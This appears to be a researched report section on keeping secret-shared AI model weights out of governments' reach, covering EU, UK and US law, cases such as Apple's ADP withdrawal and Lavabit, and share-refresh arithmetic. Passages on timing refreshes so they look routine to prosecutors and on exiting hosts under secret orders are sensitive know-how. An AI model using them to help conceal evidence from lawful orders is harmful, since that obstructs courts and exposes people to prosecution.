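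#### Switching and erasure under the EU Data Act

A customer in the European Union doesn't have to negotiate for an exit. Since September 2025, the Data Act has required cloud contracts to let customers move their data to another provider or to their own machines, or have it erased. The notice period can't exceed two months. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, after which the provider must erase it. Providers can charge only their own costs for the switch, and switching charges are banned from January 12, 2027.

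If notice and transfer take as long as the Act allows, the provider does not have to erase the data until about four months after the owner gives notice, or about ten months with the technical extension. That is too slow to stop a government that already has one share. A contract can shorten the notice and transfer periods, but it must still give the customer at least 30 days to retrieve its data. The owner should therefore also ask for the right to have any share erased within a day of a request, without going through the switching process. An American owner may need to sign through a European subsidiary, because the Act protects customers in the Union.

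#### Advance warning to the British government

A British host may have to tell the government before it changes how it stores data. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* lets the secretary of state secretly require a company that has helped with a warrant or notice to report certain planned changes a reasonable time in advance. The 2025 *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations* list a new data retention period and the closure of a service among these changes, if they would materially affect the company's ability to help.

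The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, said this requirement would not let ministers block a change, according to techUK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing*. The requirement also won't affect most specialist hosts, because the regulations exempt companies that serve no more than 10,000 people. A large cloud company should shorten its backup period before it receives such a notice.

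### What should trigger an exit

| Trigger | What the owner learns | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own choice | Nothing | Very little, unless the owner knows of an investigation |
| A lapsed canary | An order may have arrived | A court may treat the lapse as a breach of the gag |
| The order itself | An order has arrived | The exit is itself notice of the order |

A clause could end the hosting automatically when a government demand arrives, but the host would have to tell the owner that the contract had ended. A judge would probably treat that message like the coded payments in the Project Nimbus contract. The exit would also come too late, because by then the host would have to preserve the share.

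With a canary, the host sends nothing, and the owner draws its own conclusion from the missed statement. A prosecutor could still argue that the owner took the missed statement as a sign of an investigation and refreshed its shares to obstruct that investigation. The owner's best answer is that its written policy requires a refresh after every missed statement, and that most missed daily statements are accidents.

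An owner should rely mainly on a right to leave a host at any time without giving a reason, and can make departures routine by replacing one host every year. Each replacement would cut off any continuing secret order against the departing host without anyone having to reveal the order.

### When an order is expected

American law punishes the destruction of evidence even before an investigation begins. Four provisions of title 18 of the U.S. Code matter most to owners and hosts:

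| Section | What it covers | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1519 | Destroying or concealing a record to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that the person only contemplates | 20 years |
| 1512(c) | Corruptly destroying or concealing a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, which need not have started | 20 years |
| 2232(a) | Destroying or moving property to prevent a lawful seizure, whether before, during or after the search | 5 years |
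| 2703(f) | A provider's duty to preserve evidence when a government body asks | None stated |

Section 2232(a) covers transfers as well as destruction. An owner that moves its share from Virginia to Zurich to keep it from the FBI could therefore commit a crime without deleting anything.

#### Routine deletion and Arthur Andersen

The leading case on routine deletion concerns Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. In October 2001, as regulators began to examine Enron, Andersen managers repeatedly reminded employees to follow the firm's document retention policy. Employees shredded large quantities of paper until they were told to stop on November 9, the day after the Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed the firm.

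A jury convicted Andersen in 2002, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005. The trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong, or that it had a particular official proceeding in mind. The Court observed that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. A manager who tells employees to follow a valid policy under ordinary circumstances does nothing wrong.

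This gives only limited support to a regular refresh schedule. The court faulted the jury instructions and did not hold that the shredding was lawful. Congress had also passed section 1519 in 2002, partly in response to the scandal, which does not require prosecutors to prove that a person acted "corruptly". In *United States v. Gray* (2011), the federal appeals court in New York held that section 1519 applies even if no federal investigation exists or is likely.

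Routine expiry differs from obstruction largely in intent, which prosecutors usually prove from timing. If an owner's software refreshes the shares on the first of every month and an order reaches one host on the 20th, the next refresh looks ordinary. If the owner instead hears a rumor of the order on the 20th and refreshes the shares that night, a prosecutor can point to the rumor and the break in routine.

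A gag order can help the owner here, because an owner that doesn't know about an investigation can hardly intend to obstruct it, so it can keep refreshing on schedule. If the owner does find out, its lawyers may well advise it to suspend even scheduled deletion.

The owner could argue that a refresh destroys no evidence, because the weights stay the same and the owner still has a complete copy that a court can order it to produce. The prosecutor would answer that the refresh removed the only way to obtain the weights without alerting the owner. The owner's argument is also weaker if the copy is in a country where the court can't enforce an order. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

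Fearing government orders in general is different from knowing about a particular investigation. In August 2013, Silent Circle closed its encrypted email service and purged its users' data before receiving any order, according to Reason's *Feds Threaten To Arrest Email Provider for Closing Rather Than Snooping on Customers*. Its users had no warning and lost their mail. If a host destroyed a weight share in the same way, the owner could still recover the weights if it had its own copy or enough other shares.

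### After the host receives an order

A host that receives a warrant or subpoena must keep whatever it covers. If the host deletes the share, it risks contempt of court and prosecution for obstruction.

Investigators can also require a host to preserve a share before they have a warrant. Under section 2703(f), a provider must preserve existing records for 90 days when a government body asks, and for another 90 days if it asks again. No judge has to approve the request. A government that has found two hosts of a 2-of-3 split can send requests to both on the same day and get the warrants later. Refreshing the shares after that would not help, because both hosts would still have their old ones.

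The gag provision in section 2705(b) does not mention preservation requests. Unless some other law or order requires silence, an owner can ask the host to report these requests at once. The host should take legal advice first, because a warning meant to prevent a seizure can be a crime. The owner should not rush to refresh the shares in response. It can hire a lawyer, and can probably stop sending new shares to that host, since the request covers only records that already exist.

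Since August 2026, authorities in nearly all EU countries have been able to send preservation orders directly to providers in other member states. An order lasts 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If an owner has hosts in France and Germany, a single country's authorities may therefore be able to have both shares preserved without another government's cooperation.

In Britain, a company that asks for a review of a technical capability notice does not have to obey the disputed part until the review ends. But until then, the 2024 Act forbids the company to change the services concerned in ways that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. The review can last 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, and this freeze has no exemption for small companies. A host that closed its London storage during a review could therefore break the law. It is less clear whether the host could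 still delete a file at a customer's request, because the customer would only be using the service as it stands.

#### Remote locks and wiped phones

Uber used remote lockouts to keep data from investigators. When Quebec tax investigators arrived at its Montreal office with a warrant in May 2015, staff at its San Francisco headquarters remotely locked the Montreal computers. A Quebec judge later wrote that Uber's conduct looked like an attempt to obstruct justice. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Uber had used such lockouts at least two dozen times. In emails leaked in 2022, Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, ordered staff to use the "kill switch" during a raid in Amsterdam.

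Wiping a device is harder to defend than a lockout like Uber's, which deletes nothing. In late 2025, federal prosecutors in Atlanta charged a man under section 2232(a), alleging that he had deleted the contents of his phone to stop a border officer from searching it.

A host might install software that erases a share when someone unplugs the server or logs in from an unknown account. This is a sensible defense against thieves, but a prosecutor would see it as another kill switch if it erased the share during a lawful search. The contract should let the host disable the software as soon as an order arrives.

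### Apple's withdrawal of encryption in Britain

A host that cannot delete a share or mention the order may still be able to stop offering a service. Apple did so in Britain in 2025, and the government did not have to officially acknowledge the order behind the withdrawal until November 2026.

The service was Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage. It keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read the data even if it receives a warrant. In January 2025, the Home Office secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice. According to court documents cited in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, Apple had to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable" and provide access to ADP data under a warrant. The notice covered users worldwide.

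The Washington Post revealed the notice on February 7. On February 21, Apple announced that it would withdraw ADP in Britain. AppleInsider's *Apple turns off data protection in the UK rather than comply with backdoor mandate* described this as technically complying with the law without creating a back door. Apple gave no reason in its statement. It listed ten kinds of data that would lose the stronger protection, including backups, photos and notes. Apple could not switch ADP off for existing users, so it planned to make them do this themselves to keep their iCloud accounts.

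#### Two claims and two notices

Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and the Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret. In April 2025 the tribunal revealed only that Apple was suing the Home Office over the power to issue such notices. The Record's *UK court lifts secrecy veil, confirms Apple is suing British government* noted that Apple had never confirmed why it withdrew ADP, and that if a notice was the reason, the law forbade Apple to say so.

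The first notice also caused a dispute with the United States, because it covered Americans' data. On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. On October 1, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September that covered only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim on October 6 because of a "change in circumstances", and ADP remained unavailable in Britain.

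Apple filed a second claim in July 2026, which Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* describes as a challenge to the second notice. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, dates that notice itself to July, which does not fit the Financial Times article from the previous October. *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* (Martin, 2026) reports that even Privacy International, a campaign group with its own claim against the Home Office, did not know the substance of Apple's new case.

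#### The ruling of November 19, 2026

At a tribunal hearing in September 2026, the Home Office argued that it should neither confirm nor deny having given Apple a notice. The judges rejected this on November 19, finding that the Home Office had failed to show that confirmation would damage national security (Crane 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*).

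The government had already undermined its own policy. The judges inferred that it had authorized officials to brief the press about the notice. It had also let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president, but not Congress, according to a letter from two American legislators quoted in the judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice. They added that a person could find out about it by asking Google's chatbot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

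The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, and the judges can hear two of them wholly in open court, according to Stanciuc. Those two are whether the power extends to interception abroad, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security that companies offer their customers. A ruling on the security question could also affect a host that wants to sell storage for weight shares.

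#### What the withdrawal revealed

Apple's announcement told users which protection they would lose and in which country. It was strong evidence that Apple had received a notice, because The Washington Post had described one two weeks earlier. Without that leak, many people might have attributed the withdrawal to costs or some other regulation. Official confirmation came almost 21 months after the withdrawal, and the tribunal ordered it largely because so much was already public. A little-known host could not count on leaks from officials or a public statement by the American president.

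The withdrawal also gave the British government much of what it wanted. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) points out that Apple appears to have complied in effect, because it could once again read the data of British users without ADP. The freeze during a review would not prevent this kind of change, because the change increases the company's ability to help.

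An owner would want to move its share before the host weakened security. The contract can require the host to announce any such change to all customers thirty days ahead, without giving a reason, and let them leave free of charge. The government is not known to have acted against Apple for announcing such a change, but a host with only a few customers would be taking a greater risk.

### Lavabit's shutdown

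In 2013, Ladar Levison closed Lavabit, the encrypted email company he ran, which had more than 400,000 users. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, described the events in its 2014 ruling. On June 28, 2013, a judge authorized the FBI to collect data about one user's emails, such as when the user sent them and to whom, but not their contents. Levison at first refused to help. He later let the FBI install a device, but encryption made much of the data it collected unreadable.

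On July 16, the government obtained a warrant for Lavabit's encryption keys. The company used only five key pairs for all its users, so anyone with the keys could read far more than one person's traffic. After a judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys by August 2, he delivered an 11-page printout in tiny, largely illegible type. The FBI would have had to type 2,560 characters without a mistake, according to SiliconANGLE (2013). The court then imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. Levison supplied usable keys two days later and closed Lavabit on August 8.

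The Fourth Circuit made clear that Levison gave up Lavabit's keys before he closed the company, although SiliconANGLE implied that he closed it instead of giving them up. The shutdown still protected his users, because the keys were of little use once nobody was sending email through Lavabit, though they might have unlocked traffic that someone had recorded earlier.

In his message closing Lavabit, reproduced in Schneier's *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down*, Levison wrote that he could not legally explain his decision and advised people against trusting their data to any company "with physical ties to the United States". On the day of the shutdown, a prosecutor emailed Levison's lawyer that Levison may have "violated the court order", according to Techdirt's *Feds Threaten To Arrest Lavabit Founder For Shutting Down His Service*. No charges are known to have followed.

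| | Lavabit, 2013 | Apple in Britain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company withdrew | Its whole service | One encryption feature in one country |
| What the government gained | Keys, but no new email to collect | Data that Apple could read again |
| What the company told the public | That it could not legally explain its decision | That it could no longer offer the feature |
| Time until official confirmation | About eight weeks | Almost 21 months |

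Confirmation came much sooner for Lavabit because an American court unsealed papers from the case by early October 2013. Common Dreams' *FBI Targeted Snowden Through Lavabit Email Service, Unredacted Doc Confirms* (2016) reported that the name of the FBI's target came out only in March 2016, when officials forgot to black out Edward Snowden's email address in a released document, and that Levison was still forbidden to name him.

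Levison also lost his appeal against the contempt finding, because the Fourth Circuit held that a single-sentence objection had not preserved his main argument (Homan and Kincaid, 2013, *United States v. Lavabit*). An owner that pays a host to contest orders should require the lawyers to raise every serious argument at the first hearing. The contract should also let the host close its service without owing damages, so that it can close, as Levison did, if it has no better option.

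### Refreshing after the government has copied a share

An owner can make a copied share useless by refreshing the shares, though it can't retrieve the copy. In the earlier example, the secret was 7, the line was 7 + 3x and the arithmetic was modulo 11. The three hosts held 10, 2 and 5. To refresh these shares, the owner picks a random slope, here 5, and adds 5x to the line. The new line, 7 + 8x, still crosses the vertical axis at 7.

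| Host | Old share | Update (5x modulo 11) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Two new shares still give the secret. The value changes by 1 − 4 = −3 from host 1 to host 2, which equals 8 modulo 11. Going back one step from host 1 gives 4 − 8 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11, the secret.

Now suppose the government copied host 1's old share, 10, and obtains host 2's new share, 1. The value changes by 1 − 10 = −9, which equals 2, so going back one step gives 10 − 2 = 8. This is wrong, and the government can't correct it. Each of the eleven slopes the owner could have picked would make the mixed pair give a different number, so the government learns nothing about the secret from the pair.

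The owner can use the same step to leave a host. It sends host 1 no update and gives a new host, host 4, the point on the new line at x = 4. The value there is 7 + 32 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 6. Hosts 2, 3 and 4 now hold a complete 2-of-3 split, and host 1's old share no longer works with theirs. The owner does not need host 1 to delete anything, so host 1 can fully obey a preservation order.

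Enough of the other hosts must still erase their old shares. In a 2-of-3 split, at least two hosts must do so, because any two old shares reveal the secret. They must also erase their updates. If host 2 keeps its update, 10, the government can subtract it from host 2's new share, 1, to get −9, which equals 2 modulo 11. That is host 2's old share, and combining it with host 1's old share recovers the secret, 7.

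#### Where refresh fails

Refreshing the shares doesn't help if the government copies two from the same period. Suppose the first order arrives on a random day and the government reaches a second host two weeks later. If the shares are refreshed every 30 days, both copies come from the same period about 53% of the time. A weekly refresh would prevent this, so an owner that expects a determined government should refresh at least weekly if its hosts can handle the traffic.

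Preservation requests can also defeat a refresh, even before the government has copied anything. If two of the three hosts receive requests in the same period, both must keep their old shares.

Some orders continue for months and might require a host to hand over each new share as it arrives. One share still reveals nothing, but the government then needs only one other host's share, from any period, to rebuild the model. A refresh can't solve this while the host keeps receiving shares, so the owner has to leave that host out. Replacing hosts routinely helps, because the owner may never find out which of them is under an order.

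### Whether owners can obtain these terms

Large customers sometimes negotiate unusual terms, as the US Senate did with its phone companies and Israel reportedly did with Google and Amazon. But even OpenAI accepted a deletion term with an exception for legal requirements, and hosts are unlikely to give up that exception. An owner gains little by contesting the exception, because courts would not enforce a promise to delete evidence illegally.

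An owner also tends to have the most bargaining power with the hosts that are least useful for storing a share. A company that rents the owner billions of dollars of computing capacity may agree to special terms, but if it already runs the complete model, storing a share there adds no protection. A host that only stores a share earns little from it. If the share takes up 6 terabytes and storage costs $25 per terabyte each month, the host earns $150 a month, and a large cloud company won't rewrite its standard contract for that amount.

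Smaller hosts are more likely to agree to these clauses, and the owner can leave them easily, since moving 6 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 hours. But a small host may lack the money or legal staff to contest an order, so the owner may have to fund the challenge in advance.

Most of the useful terms place little burden on the host. Exit at will, no backups and deletion on a fixed schedule are close to what ordinary storage services offer. Hosts are more likely to refuse terms that take effect when an order arrives, such as automatic termination, and courts are less likely to respect them.

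### Data embassies

A hosting contract binds the host but not the government that can command it. A few states have made agreements that also bind the host's government. In 2017, Luxembourg agreed to host a "data embassy" where Estonia stores copies of important government databases. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, and the agreement protects the data from search and seizure.

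This is much stronger than any clause a host could sign, because it removes the local government's power over the data. But an AI developer can't sign a treaty, so its own government would have to sponsor the arrangement and would then have more influence over the share. The immunity also binds only Luxembourg, so if an American company ran the data centre, an American court could still order it to produce the data. If Luxembourg broke the agreement, the complaint would have to come from Estonia, because a private owner would not be a party to it.

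Some Gulf states have gone further in accommodating private customers. A 2018 Bahraini law lets the law of a designated foreign state govern data that customers from that state keep in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would allow similar arrangements, alongside data embassies reserved for foreign governments. Under the Bahraini law, the foreign state's courts can still order disclosure, so the owner mostly exchanges exposure to one government for exposure to another. This could help an American owner that wants to keep a share in the Gulf beyond the reach of local police, but it would not help if American law applied to that share and the owner's second host was in Virginia, because American courts could then reach both shares.
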